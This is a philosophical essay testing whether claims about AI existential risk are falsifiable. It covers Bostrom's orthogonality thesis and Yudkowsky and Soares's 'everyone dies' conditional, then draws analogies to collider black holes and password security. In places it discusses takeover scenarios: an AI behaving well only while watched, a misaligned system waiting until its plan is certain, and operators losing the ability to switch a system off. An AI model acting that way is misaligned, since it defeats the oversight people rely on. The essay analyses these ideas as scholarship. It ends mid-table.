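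To close the gap, Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. Their argument depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves as though there were no extra dimensions. They expressed this distance in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre.

- If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms, a black hole inside the earth would grow so slowly that the sun would die first.
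- If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

Every distance fits at least one of these headings, and those between 15 and 200 fit both. In the most extreme version, with a single extra dimension, a white dwarf about as heavy as the sun could have lasted at most a few thousand years.

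The second part is *modus tollens*. If dangerous stable black holes were possible, there would be no old white dwarfs of the right sort. Such white dwarfs exist, so those black holes are not possible. Reports about stars helped to refute a claim about what could happen on Earth because a theory connected the two.

Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Many other white dwarfs have magnetic fields that could slow the cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that neutron stars, which are denser still, were helpful but not decisive for the same reason.

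Wherever they were uncertain, they chose the assumption least favourable to their own conclusion. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Popper had recommended this for arguments from imaginary cases, in which any idealisation should be a concession to the opponent. He cited the ideal heat engine of the French engineer Sadi Carnot, where every simplification makes the engine more efficient and so favours anyone who thinks an engine can violate the laws of thermodynamics.

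### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew attention to a limit on all such reasoning. A report which concludes that a disaster is impossible has shown that it is impossible *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that we think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Even if the report had declared the disaster impossible, the total would still be about one in a million.

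Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to Mangano, who had mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It argues that the upper limit on the risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred. The risk itself would be far lower than that limit, since a mistake in the argument would not make the collider dangerous.

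If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. It therefore helped that Giddings and Mangano did not rely on Hawking radiation alone.

### Is there a similar argument about AI?

Häggström wrote in the same post that the debate about AI has no counterpart to Giddings and Mangano's paper. One would be difficult to write. Cosmic rays had been causing collisions like the collider's for billions of years, and old white dwarfs had survived them, but nobody knows of a place where advanced AIs have arisen naturally, so there is no similar evidence to cite. The laws of physics do limit how fast an AI could think and how much energy it could use, but to refute the possibility claim, somebody would have to derive from those limits that every AI must remain too weak to take control.

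The black-hole fear also involved a single mechanism, a small object that grows by swallowing matter, and physicists could calculate how fast it would grow. "Some AI could disempower humanity" covers every possible route, including force, persuasion and people gradually handing over their decisions. An argument that ruled out one route would refute only the claim that an AI could take control that way, not the general claim.

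Several authors have tried instead to show that people cannot build the kind of AI that others fear. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, that no mathematics can model well enough for a computer to reproduce. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence, because computers can run only what mathematics can express. This is an argument against technological possibility, and it can't show that intelligence is physically impossible, because human brains have it.

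One reply is that engineers may not need to model the brain. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating how grandmasters think. A machine might also be able to take control of important institutions without general intelligence in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. To answer this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that whatever is needed to disempower humanity also cannot be modelled mathematically.

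Häggström had suggested that a conclusive obstacle might be a mathematical proof that nobody could find a superintelligent design except by blind search through an astronomically large number of candidates. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a result of roughly this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal access to data about human behaviour, using machine learning to look for a program that behaves as people do. They argue that this search is computationally intractable even if the program need only do somewhat better than chance. The resources required would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the program must handle that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

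Michael Guerzhoy replied in a 2024 paper that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. A learning problem can be intractable for arbitrary data but manageable for the data people actually produce, which have patterns a learning method can exploit. Even if the proof works, it rules out only one way of building a human-like machine, and a dangerous AI doesn't have to be human-like.

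A more modest objection concerns only whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. On Häggström's reading, the physicist David Deutsch holds that true creativity involves something that people do not yet understand or know how to formalise. If so, nobody can yet write a plan for building a creative machine. But someone could still find the missing idea, or build a system that has it without understanding why.

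### Possible until excluded, or only once shown?

No actual case has yet established that an AI could disempower humanity, and none of these arguments refutes the claim. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied how scientists should describe scenarios that have been neither established nor refuted. His main example was climate change, where forecasters can sometimes say what might happen but not how likely it is. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) asks how anyone could justify such statements, including those about the worst case.

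Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, describes a dilemma between two policies. Modal falsificationism counts a scenario as possible until somebody shows that it is inconsistent with background knowledge, while modal inductivism counts it as possible only once somebody has shown that it is consistent. Scientists who follow the inductivist policy may leave out a real danger because no one has managed to model it, but those who follow the falsificationist policy must include every far-fetched scenario that nobody has refuted.

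The two policies lead to different conclusions about AI. A falsificationist will say that an AI could disempower humanity, since no accepted law forbids it. An inductivist will ask for a demonstration that the whole scenario fits what people know about computers, institutions and human behaviour, which is much harder to supply.

Betz proposed distinguishing several types of possibility instead of using a single word for both kinds of case. A forecaster could then report that a scenario has passed a consistency check, that it has failed one, or that nobody has yet managed to check it. He acknowledged that the standard rules of rational decision-making may not apply to these distinctions.

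### Claims that any combination is possible

Some claims about AI say that a whole range of things is possible. The best known is the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, want nothing except to make as many paperclips as it can. Leaving aside "more or less", the thesis has the form

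∀i ∀g ◇∃x (x has intelligence i ∧ x has goal g)

The claim is that for every level of intelligence and every goal, there could be an agent with both. This is an all-and-some statement with "could" between the "all" and the "some". One agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal would show that the two can go together, but no finite number of agents would cover all the combinations.

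A single impossible combination would refute the strict version, but observing agents can't show that a combination is impossible. If engineers built a thousand superintelligent machines and every one was kind, it might still be possible to build a cruel one, just as a moa might have lived to sixty. The critic needs a theory that rules out the combination. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would necessarily recognise what is morally right and want it. If they could prove this, highly intelligent agents with cruel goals would be impossible, and the thesis would fail for a large and important class of cases.

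The words "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allow for smaller exceptions. For example, a very simple mind presumably can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent. But the same words leave nobody able to say exactly how many exceptions would refute the thesis.

### "An AI can be charismatic"

In the LessWrong exchange about MIRI, Martin Randall listed the predictions he found in the institute's first blog post, *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). They included claims that an AI can do interesting things over the internet without a robot body, get money, be charismatic, send a ship to Mars, prove the Riemann Hypothesis and cure cancer. He thought these had aged very well, although few people accepted them in 2007. But he also called them unfalsifiable because, he wrote, even if the Claude of 2025 had no charisma, that would not falsify the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

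Observing one charismatic system would confirm the claim that an AI could be charismatic, but observing any number of dull ones would not refute it. The claim can be either confirmed or refuted only if it specifies a system and a standard, as in "this model can persuade half of these volunteers to give money to charity".

A theory could still refute some items on the list. Pure mathematics could refute the claim that an AI could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If a mathematician found a zero anywhere else, the hypothesis would be false, and no AI could prove it, however intelligent.

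## Can the claim that building AI without solving alignment ends in disaster be refuted?

The best-known version of the conditional claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They insist that this is not hyperbole.

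The claim does not depend on when, or whether, anyone builds such a system. *Book Review*, an online assessment of the book, quotes the two as admitting that they don't know whether humanity has ten years left. They think it is easier to predict what would happen once a superintelligence existed. Decades of slow progress in AI would therefore not count against the claim.

### A universal statement with a falsifier

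"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has the same form as "if anything is a swan, it is white". Let S stand for "is a superintelligence", C for "people built it with techniques and understanding like today's", and K(x, 10) for "x kills everyone on Earth within ten years of its first run". The claim is then

∀x (Sx ∧ Cx → K(x, 10))

The ten years are only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence contains no time limit, but it needs one, since everyone now on Earth will eventually die anyway.

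Suppose a laboratory switches on a superintelligence built with today's techniques on 1 March 2030, and at least one person is alive on 1 March 2040. A report of those two facts would contradict the claim. The claim therefore has a potential falsifier and is falsifiable in Popper's sense, even though nobody can make such a report today. People could also easily agree on the report, because the claim is about death. If the claim said "disempowers humanity" instead of "kills everyone", investigators in 2040 would again have to decide whether people still control their own future.

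No observation that a living person could report would refute the existence claim that some AI will disempower humanity. The conditional entails this claim only when combined with the premise that somebody will build AI without solving alignment. Refuting the conditional would not refute the existence claim, because a different AI might still take over after the first superintelligence had proved harmless.

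*Book Review* accepts the conditional but adds "probably" before "dies", so a single case of survival would no longer strictly falsify the claim. If "probably" means a 90% chance of death, the chance of surviving one superintelligence is 10%, and the chance of surviving two is 1% if the cases are independent. Survival would therefore still count heavily against the claim.

The word "current" ties the claim to a date, so the claim is not one of Popper's pure statements. One could make it pure by replacing the word with a description of the techniques. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure and let a simple algorithm adjust them while it processes trillions of words. Nobody can then tell from the numbers how the system will behave. The pure version would be that any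 species that makes a superintelligence in this way dies of it. A civilisation on another planet that had made one this way and was flourishing could refute that.

### If nobody ever builds one

The arrow in the formula is a material conditional, which is false only if its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. A universal statement of this kind is therefore true whenever nothing satisfies its "if" part. For example, in a world without swans, "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" are both true.

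Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. If the world does so permanently, "every superintelligence built with current techniques kills everyone" will be true because there will be no such superintelligences. But "every superintelligence built with current techniques makes everyone immortal" will be true for the same reason. A sentence that the ban would make true in this way is no reason to support the ban, so they must mean that if anyone *were* to build a superintelligence with current techniques, everyone *would* die.

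A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. "If I had let go of this stone, it would have fallen" is true because of the law of gravity, even though I held on to it. A generalisation that merely happens to hold does not support counterfactuals. If every coin in a man's pocket is silver, it does not follow that a copper penny would be silver if he put it there. According to *Popper on Laws and Counterfactuals* (Šuster, 2005), the received view is that "all F are G" is a real law only if it supports "if x were an F, it would be a G".

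Popper discussed these sentences in *A Note on Natural Laws and So-Called "Contrary-to-Fact Conditionals"* (*Mind*, 1949). On Šuster's account, he distinguished laws from accidental generalisations by their terms. An accidental generalisation has closed terms, as when "coin in this man's pocket" is shorthand for a list of particular coins. The terms of a law are open, so "copper" covers any piece of copper anywhere, including undiscovered pieces. Popper held that both kinds of statement support counterfactuals. The generalisation about the coins does so if we take "if this penny were in his pocket" to mean "if this penny were one of the coins on the list". Šuster objects that Popper's interpretation of such assumptions is mistaken and unnatural, and most people would indeed imagine the man adding a penny to the coins he already has.

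Popper's later account of natural necessity explains the matter better. A naturally necessary statement holds in every world with our laws, so it also applies to things nobody makes in our world.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their claim as an extrapolation from present knowledge, evidence and "institutional conduct". Institutions can change their conduct, so the claim is not a new law of nature. It is more like Popper's prediction that a thread will break, which follows from a law and particular facts about the thread and the weight it carries. To support the counterfactual about superintelligence, they need general principles about how such systems acquire goals and use power, and they need to state the conditions under which people would build one.

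The counterfactual claim entails the material one, so a superintelligence that left everyone alive would refute both. A disaster, however, could verify the material claim without verifying the counterfactual one. If a death cult built the first superintelligence and it obeyed their order to kill everyone, no human would be left to build another. "Every superintelligence people build kills everyone" would then be true, but that would not show that one built by more careful people would have done the same.

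This wording keeps the falsifier and covers systems nobody has built: "Under any conditions the laws of nature permit, a superintelligence that people trained by these methods and ran with these safeguards would kill everyone within ten years." A permanent ban would prevent anyone from testing this sentence directly, but it would not make the sentence true. Critics would have to look for a theory that contradicts it or test other consequences of the principles behind it.

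### "Aligned" defined by the outcome

People often state the conditional as "any unaligned superintelligence will kill everyone", without specifying the techniques used to build it. Suppose a superintelligence has run for ten years without killing anyone. A defender of the claim can answer that it must have been aligned. If "aligned" just means "does not kill everyone", the defender can always give this answer, because the claim has become "any superintelligence that kills everyone kills everyone". That is true whatever happens, like "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

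Yudkowsky and Soares define the word differently. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, they describe the alignment problem as largely the problem of making AIs want, and ultimately do, exactly what humans want. On this definition, a superintelligence that wanted almost what humans want would still be unaligned. The claim that every unaligned superintelligence kills everyone is then substantive, because it implies that even this one would do so.

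Other writers use "aligned" in ways that allow an aligned system to cause a disaster. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, describes a future in which AIs reliably follow orders and vicious people order theirs to attack first. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not anyone loses control of it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he adds that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Kraus considers the opposite case, in which a misaligned AI does no lasting harm because intelligence is not the same as power and because people or other AIs stop it. If "aligned" meant "harmless", these cases would be contradictory.

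Popper allowed scientists to change their definitions, but he treated the result as a new theory that they had to test. A defender who calls a superintelligence aligned only because nobody died has therefore changed the definition of "aligned" and given up the original claim.

Investigators can make the claim falsifiable again only by determining whether a system is aligned before they see what it does to the world. The claim could be that if an agreed inspection finds that a superintelligence's goals differ from those its makers intended, it will kill everyone within ten years of its release. A superintelligence that failed the inspection but left people alive after ten years would refute this. But nobody can test the claim until someone invents the inspection, and Kraus notes that nobody can look at the 500 billion numbers inside a system and see what behaviour they encode.

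### Whose success counts as "solving alignment"?

"Without solving alignment" may mean that the builders did not know how to make a superintelligence share their goals, or that the superintelligence does not share them. If the builders did not know how, but by luck their superintelligence shares their goals and no disaster follows, that would refute the claim under the first meaning but not the second.

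| What happened, with everyone still alive after ten years | Refutes "disaster unless the builders know how to align it"? | Refutes "disaster unless its goals are aligned"? |
|---|---|---|
| The builders knew how, and its goals are aligned | No | No |
| The builders did not know how, but its goals are aligned by luck | Yes | No |
| The builders did not know how, and its goals are not aligned | Yes | Yes |
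| The builders knew how but skipped the work, and its goals are not aligned | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence is about what the builders know, since it mentions their techniques and their understanding of AI, so a lucky success would refute it. They do not rule out luck altogether, but in another passage that *Book Review* quotes, they call an AI's mature preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

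The claim about the builders follows from two others. Let M stand for "its builders had a reliable method of aligning it" and A for "its goals are aligned":

∀x (Sx ∧ ¬Mx → ¬Ax)

∀x (Sx ∧ ¬Ax → K(x, 10))

Therefore ∀x (Sx ∧ ¬Mx → K(x, 10))

A lucky success makes the conclusion false, so by *modus tollens* at least one premise must be false, here the premise that ignorance always produces the wrong goals. The premise that wrong goals lead to disaster is not refuted, because the lucky system did not have wrong goals. Someone defending the claim about builders can therefore switch to the claim about goals without appearing to change position, since "without solving alignment" can describe either.

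The claim about builders is also much easier to test, because outsiders can find out what methods a laboratory used and what it knew beforehand, whereas nobody can yet read a system's goals directly. But a laboratory's knowledge is a matter of degree. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides an AI safety goal into six components, including how confident people want to be that their techniques would also work on more capable models. Suppose a laboratory is 70% confident when it switches its system on, and the system proves harmless. A defender of the claim could then say that 70% confidence counted as solving alignment, even though they would have called it reckless ignorance before the launch.

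The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" also leaves room to avoid refutation. Laboratories will change their methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, and if no disaster followed, a defender of the claim could argue that the new methods were not even remotely like the old ones. This wording would close the gaps: "If people build a superintelligence by any of the methods on this list, and these named reviewers have not accepted a proof or other agreed demonstration that its goals will be the intended ones, it will kill everyone within ten years." The list, the reviewers and the standard of proof all have to be public before the system runs.

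### How advanced is "sufficiently advanced"?

The book's website describes research by Yudkowsky and Soares as showing that "sufficiently smart AIs" will develop goals that conflict with ours. The word "sufficiently" may hide the claim that there is *some* level of intelligence from which disaster follows. With L(x) for the level of intelligence of x, that claim is

∃n ∀x (L(x) ≥ n ∧ ¬Ax → K(x, 10))

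No number of harmless systems can refute this claim. If an unaligned AI at level 15 leaves everyone alive, the dangerous level may be 16, and if another at level 16 is also harmless, the dangerous level may be 17. The conditional requires only that some level be dangerous, so failed searches cannot refute it, just as they cannot refute a purely existential claim.

The claim can be refuted if it specifies a capability level. "Every unaligned AI at level 10 or above kills everyone" entails the same claim about level 20 or above, but is not entailed by it. A harmless unaligned AI at level 15 would therefore refute the claim about level 10 and leave the claim about level 20 standing. Raising the level after such a result is like moving a prediction's deadline from 2040 to 2060. The new claim may be true, but it has less content than the old one, which has been refuted.

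Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence without referring to disaster. *Book Review* quotes their definition as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and "steering" (bringing about a chosen result) where there is substantial room for improvement. *The Problem*, an online statement of the same concerns, requires an AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A harmless system could meet either definition, so the claim remains falsifiable under both.

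These standards are still loose. The book also refers to machines smarter than humanity collectively, and a system might outdo every individual without outdoing everyone together. Yudkowsky and Soares call o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, "shallow" beside a human twelve-year-old, but they admit that it is increasingly hard to say exactly what it lacks. If nobody can say what is missing, nobody can tell when a system has acquired it, and a defender of the claim can always suspect that a harmless system still lacks it.

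In a LessWrong discussion of these definitions, one writer proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than humanity as a whole, because people had started using "superintelligence" for much weaker systems. A commenter suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead. This term names the danger directly, but it makes the conditional harder to test. An AI might be able to take over without doing so, so "Every unaligned AI that can take over will take over" is not true by definition. But when an AI has not tried, the claim's critics and defenders may have no way to agree on whether it could have succeeded.

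A testable version of the claim has to name a standard that we could observe a harmless system meeting. One such version is "Any AI built by the listed methods that outperforms the best human specialists on every test in this published set will kill everyone within ten years." The tests should cover planning, persuasion and scientific invention as well as examination questions, or defenders of the claim could reasonably say that the system was never a superintelligence. Defenders also have to raise that objection before a system passes the tests.

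### The hydra on LessWrong

A reader of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asked on LessWrong whether anyone had answered the charge that the theory was unfalsifiable. He complained that the book had no clear line of argument, only a list of possibilities that all ended in extinction. If a critic ruled out one disaster scenario, he argued, another would take its place, so no amount of evidence would be enough. He later compared refuting a single scenario to cutting off one of the hydra's heads.

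One commenter replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and that preventing one fatal defect still leaves others possible, and asked whether that made safety engineering unfalsifiable. Another rejected nearly everything in the complaint and recommended a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which lays out the case as a chain of premises. This commenter conceded that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made a series of bold near-term predictions that came true. The only one he could remember was that the AI boom would not collapse as earlier ones had.

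The complaint is right that to refute "disaster will come by route A or route B", a critic has to refute both parts, and that she can never finish if the list ends with "or by some other route". But testing the conditional does not require examining each route. If people are alive ten years after somebody builds a superintelligence in the specified way, it has not killed them by any route, including those nobody thought of. Defenders can keep rescuing the claim by proposing new routes only if it lacks a deadline or a fixed description of the system.

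The most detailed reply divided the argument into three premises:

- Minds far more intelligent than humans could exist.
- Nobody yet has a method for aligning such a mind.
- Without alignment, it could cause a catastrophe.

The commenter was unsure whether anyone could falsify the premise that superintelligence is possible, but he thought people could prove it by building a superintelligence, meeting a superintelligent alien, or deriving the possibility from scientific theory. As with other possibility claims, one actual case would be enough to establish it.

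He thought the premise about alignment was falsifiable, because a proof that some method would safely align a superintelligence would refute it. He is right, but such a proof would be difficult to obtain. "This method aligns every superintelligence" is a universal statement, so successes with any number of weaker systems would not verify it. A mathematical proof could cover every system that satisfied its assumptions, but engineers would still have to show that the real machine did.

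Refuting this premise would not refute the conditional, either. If somebody proved that an alignment method worked, people could use it to build a superintelligence safely, which would remove a reason to expect disaster. But it might still be true that anyone who ignored the method would kill everyone.

The commenter called the premise about danger less falsifiable because it concerns a risk. He argued that anyone who denies it must believe either that no superintelligence will ever be dangerous or that humanity will always be able to restrain one, and he did not think anyone could reasonably be certain of either. This is a fair defence of a premise that contains the word "could", but it does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that everyone *will* die. A critic can reject that claim and still agree that a superintelligence might be extremely dangerous.

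### A falsifier that nobody can safely look for

Another participant asked the reader how a follower of Popper would treat the claim that the nuclear bombing of hundreds of cities would be a disaster. The reader answered that people can explode one bomb in a desert, measure its effects and work out what many bombs would do to cities. He saw no equivalent test for superintelligence, because it would be too late once anyone had built one to test.

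His answer separates two meanings of "testable": whether a claim could be contradicted, and whether it could be tested safely. Popper's criterion requires only that some conceivable report contradict the claim, however dangerous that report would be to obtain. "Anyone who eats this mushroom dies within a week" is falsifiable because a diner who survived the week would refute it, but anyone who tests it by eating the mushroom dies if it is true. The conditional about superintelligence has the same structure, except that if it is true, testing it directly would bring disaster on everyone on Earth, including people who objected to the test.

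Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. They compare testing a weak AI to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would make a good real one. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that people can safely test has no realistic chance of killing everyone, so its behaviour reveals little about an AI that does. Researchers could try to recreate the dangerous situation in a laboratory, but they would need a theory of how the AI's mind works to know whether they had succeeded. Giving the AI a real opportunity to betray its makers would test that theory, but with "all of our lives on the line".

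The desert test works because physicists have good theories connecting one explosion with many. A good result with a weak AI system would refute the claim about superintelligence only if we also assumed that a stronger system would behave the same way, and defenders of the claim reject that assumption. Kraus thinks they have not explained why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to make failure irreversible. If capabilities rise gradually, what researchers learn from one generation may help with the next.

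A failed takeover attempt might also serve as a warning. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs to come later. People could survive a failed attempt and learn from it. The same participant maintains that a later AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accepts that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, and asks instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems.

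## What if the disaster is only due eventually, or alignment is called necessary for safety?

If people were still alive ten years after somebody built a superintelligence in the specified way, that would refute the conditional. But someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fear may distrust deadlines and prefer to say that every misaligned superintelligence will eventually cause disaster.

Take a disaster to be something that investigators can recognise and that could happen more than once, such as an AI killing a million people. With U for "is a misaligned superintelligence" and H(x, t) for "x causes a disaster at time t", the claim is

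∀x (Ux → ∃t H(x, t))

The claim that a misaligned superintelligence will eventually cause a disaster means that for every such system, there is some time at which it causes one. This is an all-and-some statement, like "every metal has a melting point".

### Forty harmless years

No finite record can verify this claim, just as none can verify a claim about all swans. The next misaligned superintelligence might run forever without hurting anyone.

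One black swan refutes the claim about swans, so a critic may hope that one harmless system would refute the claim about superintelligence. What she needs is a misaligned superintelligence that *never* causes a disaster:

∃x (Ux ∧ ∀t ¬H(x, t))

Suppose she finds one that has run for forty years without harming anybody. That record does not entail that it will be harmless in year 41. To be a counterexample, it must stay harmless in every future year, and no finite record, however long, can establish that.

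Someone testing the claim could complete the system's record by erasing the system. If it has left no copies and started nothing that could still do harm, it will never cause a disaster, so the claim that it eventually will is false. A defender of the claim would probably answer that it covers only systems that people leave running. Erasing a system would then no longer produce a counterexample, and the record of a system left running is never complete.

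### Soul-mates, solvents and mortality

The name "all-and-some" comes from John Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and a self-described "convinced Popperian". His examples in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) were "Everybody has a mother", "There's no smoke without fire" and "Evil-doing never goes unpunished". He compared the unfalsifiable ones to the belief that a house is haunted. Someone who sits up all night and sees nothing has not refuted the belief, since ghosts are often invisible. But rustling noises and a moving shape would count in its favour.

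Some all-and-some statements can be refuted. According to Watkins, it depends on whether the statement specifies where to look for the "some". A lonely man who has searched for years has not refuted "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", because the soul-mate could be anywhere. But investigators could refute "Everybody has a mother to whom an umbilical cord once joined him" by tracing a man's life back to its beginning and finding that he had started in a test tube.

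Directions also affect what people should expect to see. If a mermaid is in a region I can search completely, I am certain to find her. If I can search only a random tenth of the region, my chance is one in ten, and if the region grows without limit while the area I can search stays the same, my chance approaches zero. Likewise, the claim that a disaster will happen "at some time" gives nobody a reason to expect one this year, or even this century.

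Watkins was arguing against Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, who had discussed the hypothesis that every substance is soluble in some solvent. Hempel granted that no report of what did or didn't dissolve could contradict this hypothesis, but he thought that evidence could still count against it. He assessed a hypothesis by considering whether it would be true if the observed objects were the only ones in existence. If the forty years in which the superintelligence has been harmless were the only years, the claim that it will eventually cause a disaster would be false, so by this method the record counts against the claim.

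Watkins replied that a substance which has not dissolved yet may dissolve tomorrow. He also complained that the same method lets a white swan and a black shoe confirm "all ravens are black". Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, answered that Watkins had misread the theory, in which evidence can disconfirm any sentence it can confirm. Hempel was surely right that forty harmless years can be some evidence against the claim that a disaster will eventually happen. But they do not contradict that claim, and the two men agreed on that point of logic.

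Hempel also pointed out that some all-and-some statements are falsifiable "in the wider sense", when combined with a universal hypothesis. Suppose the defender adds that any misaligned superintelligence that ever causes a disaster does so within its first ten years. Together with her original claim, this entails that every misaligned superintelligence causes a disaster within its first ten years. A misaligned superintelligence that caused no disaster in that time would refute the pair, but she could then give up the added hypothesis and keep the original claim.

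The philosopher Grover Maxwell used a more familiar example, "all men are mortal", in *Corroboration without Demarcation*, his contribution to a 1974 volume of essays on Popper. If it means that every human being dies at some time, a healthy man of 200 would not refute it, since he might die at 201. Yet hardly anyone doubts it, partly because it follows from stronger claims that people can test, such as "every human being dies before the age of 150". The longest reliably recorded life lasted 122 years. If somebody reached 151, biologists would give up the figure of 150 but still believe that everyone dies, because they know a good deal about how bodies wear out.

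Watkins described all-and-some statements as "weak entailments" of scientific hypotheses, and human mortality is an example. A claim about eventual disaster could earn acceptance in the same way, if it followed from a theory of misaligned systems that had passed its own tests. A theory could also refute such a claim. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with the report that nobody has seen gold dissolve, but it contradicts the testable hypothesis that gold is insoluble. Likewise, the claim about superintelligence contradicts any theory which implies that misaligned systems of some particular design never cause disasters.

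### What a time limit costs

With s(x) for the date on which people deploy x, and dates counted in years, the version with a limit is

∀x (Ux → ∃t (t ≤ s(x) + 10 ∧ H(x, t)))

As with the conditional about current techniques, ten harmless years would now refute the claim. Watkins gives a similar example from medicine. A researcher who believes that some cure exists for a disease can keep believing it however many attempts fail. But if he believes that three years of hard work will find one, three years of hard work without success would refute his belief.

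Adding a deadline makes the defender's claim more likely to be wrong. Suppose she is 95% sure that a particular misaligned superintelligence will eventually cause a disaster, and 70% sure that it will do so within ten years. Accepting the ten-year limit raises her risk of being wrong from 5% to 30%. The extra 25 points are the probability she gives to the disaster happening after the ten years are up.

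She also has to justify choosing ten years. A misaligned system that planned well might behave perfectly until its plan was sure to succeed, and her theory may not imply how long that would take. Instead of counting from the launch, she could predict a disaster within a year of the operators losing the ability to switch the system off. That prediction could be falsified without her having to guess how long the system would wait. But investigators would need to recognise when the operators had lost control, and the test could begin only after people had lost their main protection.

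### Why nobody can observe that a system is safe

"Solving alignment is necessary for safety" mentions neither a date nor a disaster, and sounds more like engineering advice than prophecy. But if alignment is necessary for safety, then no unaligned system is safe. And if a safe system is one that will never cause a disaster, an unsafe one is a system that will cause one at some time. Applied to superintelligence, the advice therefore comes to the same thing as the prophecy:

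∀x (Ux → ∃t H(x, t))

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out what this form implies for computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). The paper begins with the prediction that somebody will guess a certain six-character bank password. A successful guess would verify the prediction, but without a time limit nothing can falsify it.

He then defines Y as the set of passwords that will keep their accounts from harm. When a thief guesses a password, we learn that it was not in Y, but we can never observe that a password is in Y, because that depends on everything that will happen to it later. Herley calls a set "untestable" if nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it.

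Now let X be the set of passwords with at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use this familiar rule as their example. To call it necessary for security is to say that every member of Y is also in X:

Y ⊆ X

To refute this, a critic must produce a secure password that breaks the rule, which is one in Y but not in X. She can't, because she can't observe that any password is secure. This is Herley's whole proof, and it holds for any definition of harm, provided that people can recognise harm when it happens. Herley says he has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule can reply that somebody may guess it tomorrow.

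To call the rule *sufficient* is to say that every member of X is also in Y:

X ⊆ Y

One stolen password that complied with a rule would refute the claim that following the rule is enough to keep a password safe. Observation can therefore show that a precaution is not enough, but not that it is more than people need. Herley warns that this makes it easy to slide from calling a precaution sufficient to calling it necessary. A random password of forty characters is very probably enough to defeat guessing. Someone who then insists that nothing shorter will do can't be refuted by observation, and can cite the same unguessed passwords as support.

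Changing the definition of "secure" doesn't help much. If a secure password is one that withstands 10¹⁴ guesses, anyone can check whether a short password is secure, but the result doesn't show whether a thief will get into the account. That requires an assumption about thieves. Herley and van Oorschot observe that a successful attack can refute the assumption that attackers *cannot* do something, but no observation can refute the assumption that they *can*. The rule that passwords must be long relies on the second kind of assumption.

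Saying only that harm *can* happen without the precaution does not help either. Herley regards this as a tautology, because anything can happen unless a precaution has made it impossible.

### From passwords to superintelligence

A safe system here means one that will never cause a disaster. The same argument then applies to claims about alignment, assuming inspectors can tell which systems are aligned.

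| Claim | What would refute it | Could a finite record contain it? |
|---|---|---|
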